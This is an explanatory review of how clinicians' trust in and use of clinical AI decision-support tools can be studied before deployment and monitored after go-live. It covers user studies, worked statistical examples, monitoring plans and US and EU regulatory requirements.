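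The dispute over the Polish results shows that researchers need more than measurements of unaided performance before and after deployment. They also need a comparison group of clinicians who never use the tool but see similar patients in the same months, and they need to measure the first group again after it stops using the tool. The invented detection rates below show how these additions would separate three explanations that produce the same result in a simple before-and-after comparison.

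| Explanation | Before go-live | Tool in routine use, but off for these patients | Months after removal | Colleagues without the tool, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of skill | 28% | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Less attention while the tool is in use elsewhere | 28% | 22% | 28% | 28% |
| Later patients have fewer adenomas | 28% | 22% | 22% | Falls from 28% to 22% |

Ideally, researchers would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the tool. The Polish trial randomised by date instead, so every endoscopist used the tool and none could serve as a comparison. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with the tool and one without. The order would have to vary between doctors, because those who start with the tool may carry its effects into the period without it.

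Such a study needs about 800 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%, and more if results differ widely between doctors. With 100 examinations before and 100 after, a single endoscopist's rate can rise or fall by 12 percentage points by chance. Periodic checks of unaided performance could therefore reveal a decline across a department long before they could identify the individual doctors affected.

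## Why tests before deployment miss these changes

Many of the changes in the earlier cases took months to appear. Clinicians at Penda Health made almost five times as many requests to AI Consult in July as in April, and residents in New York opened their risk calculator less often after the first 90 days. Most pre-deployment user studies are too short to capture such changes. Longer studies would solve only part of the problem, because their participants, cases and questions also differ from those in routine care. Two user studies published in 2026 show what such tests measure well and how they differ from routine care.

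### AICare: 16 clinicians in a quiet office

AICare is software that uses past visits to predict whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. It plots the risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most and adds a short text from a language model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested it with 16 clinicians from three hospital departments in China, recruited through professional contacts. The clinicians ranged from medical students to chief physicians with more than 20 years' experience.

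Each clinician spent 60 to 75 minutes with a researcher in a quiet office. After ten minutes of training, the clinician assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the patient's data. Nine clinicians began with AICare and seven with the summary, which limited the effect of practice on the comparison.

| Average result | Without AICare | With AICare | Could the difference be chance? |
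|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | Unlikely |
| Confidence in own assessment (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.7 | Unlikely |
| Time per case (12 clinicians) | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | Yes |
| Correct assessments (8 clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% | Yes |

Because every clinician worked under both conditions, the study could detect a fall in workload with only 16 people. The clinicians also became more confident, but the study was too small to establish whether AICare made them more accurate. Eight clinicians with five cases each made 40 assessments per condition, so the difference between 62.5% and 72.5% accuracy comes from four assessments.

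Screen recordings also showed that the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts test the AI's reasoning, while novices use its output to structure their own reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues say AICare is already in daily use at the participating hospitals, and they plan to study its use over longer periods. But their test was set up like a pre-deployment study, with past cases, a researcher in the room and no patient waiting.

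### An online experiment with 21 written cases

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. In a single session, each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice and answered three questions about their trust in it, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then learned whether the advice had been right. Participants gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

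The researchers knew in advance whether each piece of advice was right, which hospital staff do not. They could therefore assess appropriate reliance by counting how often participants accepted or rejected correct advice, and how often they accepted or rejected incorrect advice.

| | Accepted | Rejected, or no answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) |
| Wrong advice | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

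Participants made the appropriate choice in 66% of cases. Someone who rejected everything would have managed 52%.

The experiment also measured trust and behaviour separately. After adjustment for other factors, participants trusted wrong advice 0.77 points less than right advice on average, yet they still accepted half of the wrong advice. A study that measured only trust would not have shown how often they accepted it.

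The task did not match most participants' jobs, since nurses do not usually make all the diagnoses in primary care or prescribe on their own. A language model drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, so they may not reflect current practice.

Trust did not change consistently during the session. In one half of the sample, it fell from 5.0 at the first case to 3.2 at the last. In the other half, it went from 4.8 to 4.3 with no clear downward trend. The two halves saw different cases, and only one half had a time limit, so the researchers could not tell what caused the difference. If the choice of 21 cases can change the trend, a short test is a poor guide to how trust will develop over a year.

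### Who takes part, and under what conditions

People who volunteer to test a tool are often those who want it to work. In the online experiment, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point question about wanting to use AI reported about 0.4 points more trust in the advice. Recruiting through contacts, as the AICare researchers did, or running an informal trial with a few interested doctors, as four radiologists in Brisbane did, could select for such people.

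Suppose 8 of a department's 40 doctors are enthusiasts who would use a new tool for 80% of their patients, while the other 32 would use it for 20%. Uptake will be 80% in a pilot with only the enthusiasts. If all 40 doctors see equal numbers of patients, uptake across the department will be 32%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Novelty can distort a test in either direction. Clinicians may open a tool out of curiosity and stop once they know what it does. They may also do worse at first because they are still learning. IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI*, a web page from a research network that works on evaluating new surgery and devices, explains that clinicians need time to learn when to trust a system. Until then, the combined performance of clinician and software will fluctuate. AICare's users felt they had a lot to learn before they could use it, and a few weeks of practice might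 have changed their opinion.

Clinicians may also check the AI's output more thoroughly than usual when they know a researcher is recording their screen. This could explain some of the careful checking by AICare's senior users. Similarly, endoscopists in colonoscopy trials may have searched harder when they knew the software was on.

Checking also takes time, which participants in a quiet office have. AICare's senior users averaged 132 seconds per case with the tool and 114 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, a doctor who sees 40 patients a day would need an extra 12 minutes. The doctors in rural Beijing who see about 75 patients a day would have little time for this. Zhu and colleagues warn that a system that requires constant checking could become a burden in daily work.

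It is harder to predict how the absence of liability affects reliance on the AI. Participants in the online experiment lost ten points for a mistake, whereas a mistake in a hospital can injure a patient and lead to a lawsuit. Fear of these consequences made some Brisbane radiologists examine every false mark and made some Duke physicians uneasy about dismissing a sepsis warning. Other clinicians might refuse to follow any advice they can't verify. A test without real consequences could therefore overstate or understate reliance.

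### Too few cases to learn from errors

A tester may finish a study without seeing the system fail. If the system errs in 2% of cases, a tester who reviews 30 cases has about a 55% chance (0.98^30) of seeing no errors. A clinician who uses it for 600 cases will see about 12 on average.

| Cases seen | Errors expected | Chance of at least one error | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% | Under 1% |
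| 30 | 0.6 | 45% | 12% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 60% |
| 600 | 12 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The last column matters because clinicians can rarely predict when a system will err again from a single error. British radiologists learned that their lung-nodule tool could miss growths in the middle of the chest, a pattern people can see only after several similar misses. If a system errs in 2% of cases and a quarter of those errors are of one type, that type occurs in 0.5% of cases. A clinician will meet about three such errors in 600 cases, while a tester with 30 cases has only a 14% chance of meeting one. These figures are optimistic because a clinician who meets an error may not notice it.

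Researchers can partly solve this problem by deliberately adding errors. Zhu and colleagues included cases in which AICare's prediction was wrong, and Choudhury and colleagues made more than half of their recommendations wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a clinician would need to see about 550 cases to encounter 11 errors. By putting many errors in one session, researchers can efficiently learn how people respond to bad advice.

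But frequent errors also change how people behave. People have good reason to check a system's next answer after seeing several wrong ones, and good reason to stop checking after seeing 50 right ones in a row. Automation bias is most likely to develop after a long run of right answers, which the experiment did not include. Its participants accepted half of the wrong advice even though they had been told of earlier errors, so clinicians using a usually accurate system might accept more. They might also accept less, because they are treating real patients.

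Participants in the online experiment also received feedback after every case, but clinicians who dismiss a sepsis warning may never learn what happened to the patient. Their trust may therefore adjust much more slowly, or settle at a level that the system's accuracy does not justify.

### Too many patients with the disease

Test cases often include a much higher share of patients with the disease than real practice does. This makes alerts appear more reliable in the test, even if the software works equally well in both settings. Suppose a system flags 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in a test where half have the disease and in a clinic where 2% do.

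| | Test | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 18 |
| False alerts | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90% | 15.5% |
| Patients with the disease whom the system misses | 50 | 2 |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 90% | 99.8% |

Nine out of ten alerts are right in the test, but in the clinic there are more than five false alerts for every correct one. A clinician who took part in the test may decide that the software has become worse or that the vendor exaggerated. She would also have learned to be too suspicious of negative results, since one in ten is wrong in the test but only about one in 440 is wrong in the clinic.

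Researchers include so many patients with the disease because testing would otherwise take too long. At a frequency of 2%, a tester would need to review 500 cases to see ten such patients, which would take almost 17 hours at two minutes per case. As a compromise, researchers could show testers only alerts, of which 15 or 16 in every 100 are correct. Testers would then see a realistic share of false alarms, but not the long stretches without an alert.

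Not every test has this problem. In AICare's obstetric data, 54% of the women gave birth early because all of them were expecting more than one baby, so a test in which half the women gave birth early is realistic. It is less clear whether the mix of dialysis cases from the regional hospital was realistic. Zhu and colleagues report that five of the ten patients died within a year, but their accuracy figures for the model fit only three deaths. In the full data from that hospital, 27% of patients died within a year.

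### Staff and software that do not change

The people and the system usually stay the same throughout a test. If a quarter of a hospital's staff leaves each year, only 56% of those who were there at go-live will remain after two years. The replacements for those who left will have learned about the tool from colleagues, along with any misconceptions and workarounds those colleagues have developed.

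Changes to other software can also disrupt a tool that worked well in testing. Newton and colleagues describe this happening to a tool that helped emergency doctors diagnose blood clots in the lungs, about a year after go-live, and to an insulin-dosing tool after more than five years of use. In both cases, the hospital had changed a related computer system. Even a thorough test of the tool itself could not have predicted these disruptions.

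Language models can change faster than hospital staff do. Zhu and colleagues' experiments took only a month, yet they list three versions of the language model DeepSeek as the source of AICare's written advice. Clinicians' opinions of advice from one version may not apply to advice from the next.

### Stated trust and voluntary ratings

AICare's users rated their trust at 5.2 out of 7 on average, but the researchers asked them only once, after the last case, so the rating cannot show whether trust was rising or falling, or whether users trusted the system more when it was right.

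Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust in Clinical AI* that this weakness is common in the field, because much of the research measures trust when a clinician first encounters a prototype, often outside the clinic. In their view, trust starts to form earlier, through the developer's reputation, colleagues' opinions and published evidence, and continues to change through training, use and monitoring. They cite a survey of radiologists who used BoneXpert, a program that estimates bone age. Of these, 71% considered performance data and published studies the most important reasons for their trust. Although the program was meant to automate the task, 82% still assessed the X-rays themselves to some degree.

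These findings support the argument that a session with a prototype misses important influences on trust. But Browne and colleagues relied on other researchers' case studies and did not follow any clinicians over time. Three of the five authors worked at Philips, which sells medical technology.

Voluntary ratings have a different weakness, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally willing to give them. Suppose clinicians like 900 of 1,000 answers and dislike 100. If they rate a third of the answers they like and one in twenty of those they dislike, the system will receive 300 positive ratings and 5 negative ones. Its approval rate will be 98%, although clinicians disliked 10% of its answers. A similar imbalance may explain why 99.5% of Penda's ratings were positive.

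Missing data can also distort results even when researchers require an answer. In the online experiment, 50 decisions went unrecorded because time ran out, and Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Without them, participants rejected 13% of the correct advice instead of 16%. The effect is small because only 3.5% of decisions were missing, whereas most of the answers at Penda went unrated.

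### Measures that do not fit the work

Measuring behaviour instead of opinion does not solve every problem. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that judge decision support by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP), and gives four reasons why these measures can mislead.

Clinicians may follow only part of the advice, postpone a decision or get another idea from it, rather than accept or reject the advice as a whole. In the Kenyan trial, for example, clinicians followed 57% of the red alerts only in part. The online experiment could not record such responses because it offered only two buttons.

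The AI's advice may also come at a different point in practice than in a test. Test participants typically read a case, see the advice and then decide. In a hospital, the same advice may arrive after the doctor has placed the order, when it is no longer useful. Physicians at Duke complained about calls that came after they had already ordered blood cultures.

Third, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that the AI's task is often only part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. Most experiments count a wrong diagnosis as harmful, but it might prompt a doctor to order a test or see the patient again sooner, which might benefit the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues do not show how often this happens, and an unnecessary test can also do harm.

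Finally, clinicians may find uses that the developers did not plan. Some use an AI's explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or to talk to a patient. The doctors in rural Beijing who looked up drugs in Brilliant Doctor had also found an unplanned use, which a test of how often they accepted its diagnoses would have missed.

Sivaraman and colleagues still see a use for these measures, but they recommend placing the AI within a realistic version of the clinician's whole task. In a radiology study, for instance, participants could write a normal report instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a diagnosis. However, free text is harder to score. Choudhury and colleagues could count exactly how much wrong advice people accepted because participants had only two choices. A study that allows partial agreement needs experts to judge each response, and in the Kenyan studies experts often disagreed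 about whether a visit contained an error.

### What DECIDE-AI asks of early live studies

Neither of the two 2026 studies involved real patients in live care. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report from studies of the next stage, when a small number of clinicians start using an AI system for actual care. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, explains how DECIDE-AI relates to SPIRIT-AI, which covers the plan for a larger trial, and CONSORT-AI, which covers the report of its results.

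The checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the intended patients and users, current practice, the point in care at which the system will be used, and its expected effects, including those on patients. The guideline also suggests that the study's summary mention the main safety measures and the human factors examined, meaning how well the system suits the people who work with it.

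These requirements address several weaknesses of tests in an office. In a live study, clinicians have real patients, limited time and legal responsibility, and the disease is as common as in practice. The radiotherapy review adds that researchers should record how clinicians check, override or act on the AI's advice from the start, before its accuracy has been established.

But DECIDE-AI covers what researchers should report, not how long they should observe, and a short live study can still mislead. For example, a study of only the first month of Penda's automatic checks would have found little effect on treatment errors, because the clear improvement came later.

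### A literature of early and undated studies

Published studies done after deployment do not fully make up for these weaknesses, because many of them are also early. In Newton and colleagues' review, 33 of the 70 measurements fell in the first six months. The few papers in the review that reported more than one point in time generally did so because they combined several methods, not because they set out to track change.

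Newton and colleagues also had to exclude 196 otherwise eligible papers that did not state how long after go-live the researchers had collected their data. The review includes 67 papers, so about three-quarters of the eligible papers left this out. Readers of such papers cannot tell whether clinicians' complaints came from their first week or their fifth year. Newton and colleagues want reporting guidelines to require this timing.

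Even a stated date can be ambiguous. Some hospitals start with one ward and expand later, so "six months after implementation" may mean six months of experience for one clinician and two weeks for another. Hospitals also update systems after deployment, but papers rarely describe the changes.

### The case for early tests

Early tests can find faults in the design without taking much of clinicians' time. The AICare sessions took at most 20 hours of it in total. Several participants found the risk chart cluttered when it showed many measurements at once. Obstetricians needed a timeline in weeks of pregnancy instead of calendar dates. One chief physician noticed that the language model had mentioned a digestive disease that the patient's data did not show. The developers can correct all of these problems before they affect patients or damage the system's reputation.

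Staff can also foresee some problems without using the system. Before the system went live in Brisbane, staff correctly predicted that there would be too many marks to check and a lack of training, but the hospital prevented neither problem.

Some experiments are ethical only with written or past cases, such as deliberately giving 68 clinicians wrong advice to see how many accept it. With written cases, researchers can also give every clinician the same information, so that differences in response come from the clinicians and not from their patients.

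A weakness of long studies is that the software may change before the results appear. For example, the detailed analysis of the first version of AI Consult came out in 2026, after Penda had replaced that version. A hospital choosing a product in 2026 may learn little from the analysis about the quality of current language models. It can still learn that slow internet discourages use and that busy clinicians prefer short answers, since these findings depend less on the model.

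A bad result in an early test is often more informative than a good one. If clinicians in a quiet office can't find the important part of the output, clinicians on a busy ward are unlikely to do better without design changes or more training. Even if the office clinicians find it, those on the ward may not have time to look. Success in a pilot is therefore necessary for most systems but far from sufficient. Kouri and colleagues' analysis does not support the idea that pilot testing alone raises uptake.

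| Question | Can an early test answer it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can clinicians find and understand the output? | Yes | Even a few users will run into the worst faults |
| Do clinicians make better decisions on a given set of cases? | Yes, with enough cases | The same people can work with and without the tool |
| Will clinicians accept wrong advice? | Partly | Researchers can add errors, but far more often than they occur in practice |
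| Which problems do staff expect? | Yes | Staff know their own workload and equipment |
| How many clinicians will still use the tool after six months? | No | Novelty, colleagues, training and workload all change |
| Will they check less after hundreds of correct answers? | No | Testers see too few cases |
| Which workarounds will they invent? | Only the obvious ones | Many workarounds respond to local delays, rules and shortages |
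| Will clinicians lose skill? | No | This requires measuring unaided performance over months |

A hospital can still use early results to make predictions about the months after go-live. It can use the system's sensitivity and specificity, along with the local frequency of the disease, to calculate that about 15 or 16 of every 100 alerts should be correct. If clinicians know this figure before the first alert appears, they will be less likely to think the false alarms mean the system has failed.

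## How to follow trust and use after go-live

Clinicians run into problems even with systems that other clinicians helped to design. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2023), in *Does Involving Clinicians in Decision Support Development Facilitate System Use Over Time?*, reviewed 23 studies of such systems in hospitals. Clinicians had contributed through usability tests, interviews or regular design meetings. Ten studies reported that users found the finished system easy to use, but users still met barriers, both shortly after go-live and years later. No study compared systems designed with and without clinicians, so it is unknown how much their involvement helped. Two studies described its effects. In one, quick rounds of changes during the first year helped keep clinicians using the system. In the other, a lack of early and continued contact with users over the first 18 months made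 them less willing to accept it.

Hospitals have no established method for following trust and use after go-live. *Methods used to evaluate clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Baysari and colleagues, 2023) found 129 studies of acceptance and use in hospitals, but few followed use over time, and researchers seldom used interviews or observation in the early phases. But the gaps in the Brisbane, Kenyan and Polish studies suggest what a hospital should record and when.

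### A monitoring plan

| When | Step | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One to three months before go-live | Run the software silently | How many alerts to expect and how many are correct |
| Before go-live, from a year of records | Record a baseline | How clinicians perform without the tool |
| From the first day | Log every output, view and response | Whether advice reached anyone and what they did next |
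| Monthly at first, then quarterly | Review a random sample of followed and rejected advice | Whether clinicians follow the right advice |
| At about 1, 6 and 12 months | Interview and observe staff, including some of the same people | What clinicians believe and which workarounds they use |
| Once or twice a year | Measure performance with the tool off | Whether clinicians have lost skill or attention |
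| After software updates and large staff changes | Repeat the sample review and some interviews | Whether earlier results still hold |

In a silent run, the software analyses current patients but does not show its output to the clinicians treating them. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American membership body that includes health systems and technology companies, puts this step before the first pilot. If 150 of 1,000 silent alerts are correct, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is 15%, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. With 100 alerts, the margin is about seven points. The hospital can also count how many correct alerts came after a doctor had started treatment.

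The hospital has to decide beforehand what to do about silent alerts that point to immediate danger. At Penda Health, a patient died after the software produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. A doctor from outside the ward could check the most serious silent alerts each day, although any intervention would slightly change the baseline.

A silent run can also expose a tool that looks good only on standard measures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes a case in *AI Monitoring*. A model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital ranked patients well enough to pass the usual test, but most of those it flagged as high-risk did not return. IHI warns that a care team will quickly learn to ignore alerts if only one or two in ten are correct. Whether they do depends on how much work it takes to check an alert.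 A doctor may accept nine false alarms for one early warning of sepsis if each false alarm takes ten seconds to rule out.

The baseline should cover the outcomes the tool is meant to improve, such as the time from arrival to antibiotics. A full year of baseline data includes every season, which would have removed one of the doubts about the Polish colonoscopy results. Before go-live, staff should also answer a few questions about trust, worded the same way the hospital will word them later.

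A useful log records the time, the software version, the output, whether it appeared on screen, whether anyone opened it, how the clinician responded and a code identifying the clinician. The logs of Penda's first version lacked this code. To calculate uptake, the hospital also needs to count the eligible patients for whom nobody used the tool.

For the sample review, experienced clinicians judge whether each piece of advice was right, without knowing whether their colleague followed it. Two reviewers should judge some of the same cases, because experts often disagree. To find patients whom the software missed, the hospital can start with all patients who eventually received the diagnosis and check which of them never had an alert. A random sample works poorly for this because missed patients are so rare.

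Interviews at one month can reveal technical faults and missing training while the hospital can still correct them quickly. At six months clinicians have settled habits, and at twelve they have had time to notice delays and new errors. Some of the same people should take part each time, so that the hospital can tell whether clinicians have changed their minds or the staff has changed. Interviewers should also seek out people who ignore the tool. The hospital also needs to observe clinicians at work to find workarounds that a log does not show.

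A hospital can measure how clinicians perform without the tool by switching it off for some patients. If that would endanger the patients, clinicians can assess past cases without the tool instead. They may concentrate harder in such a test than on an ordinary day, so the test is better at detecting lost skill than reduced attention.

Software updates can make all of these results out of date. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025), CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, advise hospitals to set up ways for vendors to report model changes, because a change may require an unplanned check. Staff turnover should also prompt a new check. For example, a hospital could repeat the interviews when a third of a ward's staff have joined since the last round.

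### One rate, two opposite explanations

Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts a month, of which 150 are correct. In the first month, clinicians follow 600 alerts, including 135 of the correct ones. A year later, they follow 400. The fall from 60% to 40% could be good or bad, depending on how many of those 400 alerts were correct.

| Alerts per month | First month | A year later, if clinicians have learned to discriminate | A year later, if they have stopped looking |
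|---|---|---|---|
| Followed in total | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct alerts followed | 135 | 130 | 60 |
| Correct alerts rejected | 15 | 20 | 90 |
| False alerts followed | 465 | 270 | 340 |
| False alerts rejected | 385 | 580 | 510 |
| Appropriate responses | 520 (52%) | 710 (71%) | 570 (57%) |

If clinicians have learned to tell correct alerts from false ones, they still act for 87% of the patients who need it and respond to far fewer false alarms. If they have stopped looking at the alerts, they follow 40% of both the correct and the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. In that case, they reject correct alerts for about 90 patients a month, up from 15.

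The last row of the table shows that even the share of appropriate responses can mislead. It rises in both cases because most alerts are false, so clinicians who reject more alerts are right more often. The hospital therefore needs to report separately the share of correct alerts that clinicians follow and the share of false alerts that they reject.

Reviewers do not have to check all 1,000 alerts to get these figures. Among the 600 rejected alerts, 20 (3%) are correct in the first case and 90 (15%) in the second. If reviewers examine 100 rejected alerts chosen at random, they should find about 3 correct ones in the first case and 15 in the second, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large. They can estimate how many followed alerts were correct in the same way, from a sample of 100. In the first case, about 33 of those should be correct, which scales to roughly 130 of all 400.

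Clinicians who follow 40% of alerts, whether correct or false, may have stopped reading them, or may read each one carefully but find nothing that helps them tell the two kinds apart. A log of which alerts they open can help distinguish these explanations. If clinicians open 90% of alerts but still follow correct and false ones at the same rate, the problem is more likely to be what the alerts show than how closely clinicians read them.

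Reviewers can also mistake a correct alert for a false one when early treatment succeeds. They should therefore judge each alert by the information available at the time as well as by the later outcome.

### How to link changes to patients' outcomes

The Kenyan trial showed that better responses to alerts do not guarantee better outcomes. A hospital that introduces a tool everywhere on one day has no comparison group for measuring its effect. In a stepped rollout, the hospital switches the tool on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compares them with the wards still waiting.

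| Wards | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Off | On | On | On |
| C and D | Off | Off | On | On |
| E and F | Off | Off | Off | On |

Between months 4 and 9, the hospital can compare wards with and without the tool during the same weeks. A bad flu season or a new antibiotic policy would affect both groups. Every ward eventually gets the tool, so staff can accept this design more easily than a trial that leaves some wards without it.

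The design is weakest for slow changes in trust and use. By the end of month 9, wards A and B have had the tool for only six months, and from month 10 every ward has it. If clinicians stop reading the alerts in their tenth month with the tool, the hospital cannot compare them with colleagues who have never had it. Doctors who rotate between wards may also carry habits from one group to another, and with only six wards, one unusual ward can distort the result. An average effect over all months may hide a benefit that fades, so the analysis should estimate the effect separately for each period since a ward received the tool.

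An interrupted time series needs no second group. The hospital measures an outcome every month for at least a year before go-live, extends the earlier trend and compares it with what happens afterwards. For example, the average time to antibiotics might fall by two minutes a month in the year before go-live, from 180 minutes to 158. If that trend continued, the time would fall from 156 to 134 minutes over the next year even if the tool had no effect. Someone who compared only the two yearly averages, 169 and 145 minutes, would wrongly attribute the 24-minute improvement to the tool.

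But a time series cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time, such as the suspension of Poland's screening programme. Data from similar units without the tool, such as the five comparison units in the Stanford colonoscopy study, would help detect such changes. A time series also works best when an effect begins on a clear date, but trust and use may change over many months.

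Either design can mislead if the tool changes which patients are counted. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis a year, of whom 20 die. After go-live, alerts lead doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, including 2 who die and would have died anyway. Mortality among sepsis patients falls from 20% to about 15%, although the tool has saved nobody. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this error but makes any real effect harder to detect.

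### What each warning sign calls for

A hospital can respond to a problem by changing the level of risk that triggers an alert, having the developer update the model, retraining staff, redesigning how advice reaches them, restricting the tool or withdrawing it.

| Warning sign | What to check first | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reject most alerts, and reviewers agree with them | Whether the patients or the input data have changed | Retune |
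| Clinicians open correct alerts but reject them | Whether they misunderstand what the tool does | Retrain |
| Clinicians do not open alerts, or open them after they have acted | Speed, timing and number of clicks | Redesign |
| Clinicians accept more and more wrong advice | Whether they still form their own view first | Retrain with real errors, or show the advice later |
| The tool fails in one ward or group of patients | Results for each ward and group | Restrict |
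| Performance with the tool off falls | Whether colleagues without the tool show the same fall | Restrict, with regular practice without it |
| Patients come to harm, or changes bring no benefit | Whether clinicians can manage safely without it | Withdraw |

The middle column matters because the obvious response, training clinicians to take alerts more seriously, would do harm if they are right to reject the alerts.

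Retuning usually exchanges one kind of error for another. A higher threshold might cut the 1,000 monthly alerts to 500 and the correct ones from 150 to 130. The positive predictive value would rise from 15% to 26%, but 20 patients would lose their warning. Suppose clinicians then follow 80% of the correct alerts, or 104. Patients would be better off if clinicians had stopped looking at alerts and were following only 60 correct ones before the change, but worse off if they had been following 130. The right threshold depends on how clinicians respond as well as on the model's accuracy.

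IHI recommends setting thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep a tool, and CHAI includes clear criteria for withdrawal among the first steps in managing one. Hospitals can agree on these thresholds and criteria more easily before go-live, when nobody has a successful launch to defend. A hospital might require a review whenever clinicians follow fewer than 70% of correct alerts in two successive samples.

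Withdrawing the tool carries a risk if clinicians have come to depend on it. Unless it is causing immediate harm, the hospital should first measure how well they work without it and tell them the date it will be withdrawn.

### Whether coaching, feedback and fewer alerts help

The best evidence for coaching is the fall in unresolved red alerts at Penda. However, Penda also improved the software during the same weeks, and the clinicians who had ignored the most alerts later began ignoring more of them again.

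Less evidence supports giving clinicians feedback about patients' outcomes. Physicians at Duke asked for it, but the sepsis studies did not test whether clinicians who receive it respond better to the next alert.

The evidence for fewer alerts is mostly indirect. It consists of Ancker and colleagues' finding that more reminders were linked to lower acceptance, and clinicians' reports of relief from alert fatigue in Newton's main review.

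To prove that this remedy had worked, the hospital in the 1,000-alert example would have to show that clinicians now followed more of the 150 correct alerts. As with the pharmacists' drug alerts, a higher acceptance rate would not be enough.

Because the evidence is weak, a hospital should treat each remedy as an experiment. It could coach a randomly chosen half of its wards first and, three months later, compare how clinicians in the two halves respond to correct and false alerts. Introducing coaching, new thresholds and a new screen in the same month might help patients sooner, but the hospital would not learn which of the three to keep.

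### Staff time and surveillance

If one review takes ten minutes, reviewing 200 alerts takes about 33 hours, or twice that if two people judge every case. This is feasible for one important system but not for every tool in a large organisation. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the hospital group CommonSpirit tracks 260 active AI tools on its dashboard. Reviewing 200 cases per tool every quarter would take almost 35,000 hours a year, the work of about 20 full-time staff.

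Many of these tools probably do administrative work and need much less attention. IHI suggests sorting tools by risk and most closely monitoring those that influence the treatment of acutely ill patients. Some organisations assign each tool to a team of a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring and still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Monitoring is harder for small clinics, whose difficulties include limited IT, stretched compliance teams and high staff turnover, according to CHAI.

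Besides taking money and time, monitoring can cause the over-reliance it is meant to detect. A log that can reveal automation bias also records how often a clinician rejected advice, how long she looked at it and what happened to her patient. If she worries that a manager or a lawyer will use the record against her, she may accept advice she doubts because a rejection is harder to defend.

Individual figures are also unreliable. If a doctor receives 20 correct alerts in a year and follows 14 of them, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Hospitals can reduce both problems by replacing names with codes, reporting results for whole departments and showing individual figures only to the clinician concerned. Staff should know before go-live what the hospital records, who can see it and whether it can affect their employment. Penda's rankings went beyond these limits, and the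 study did not test whether they added anything to the coaching.

### What regulators and accreditors require

American law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software is excluded. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, reproduces the four legal conditions. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. This condition concerns the software's intended purpose and does not require hospitals to check whether clinicians with two minutes per patient carry out this review.

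Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that excluded software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it reaches the market. Lawyers' summaries of the new guidance seem to conflict over automation bias. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA warns of it and still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions. They could both be right if the FDA removed the discussion under one condition and kept the warning under another.

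For AI that does count as a device, the FDA has asked about clinicians' behaviour but has not set rules for it. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will perform in changing conditions. It asks, among other things, how patterns of use and users' interactions affect a device's performance over time. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA described the document as a basis for discussion, not as draft or final guidance.

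The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on hospitals as "deployers" of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also inform affected workers and their representatives when they use such a system in the workplace. The Act's text, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use".

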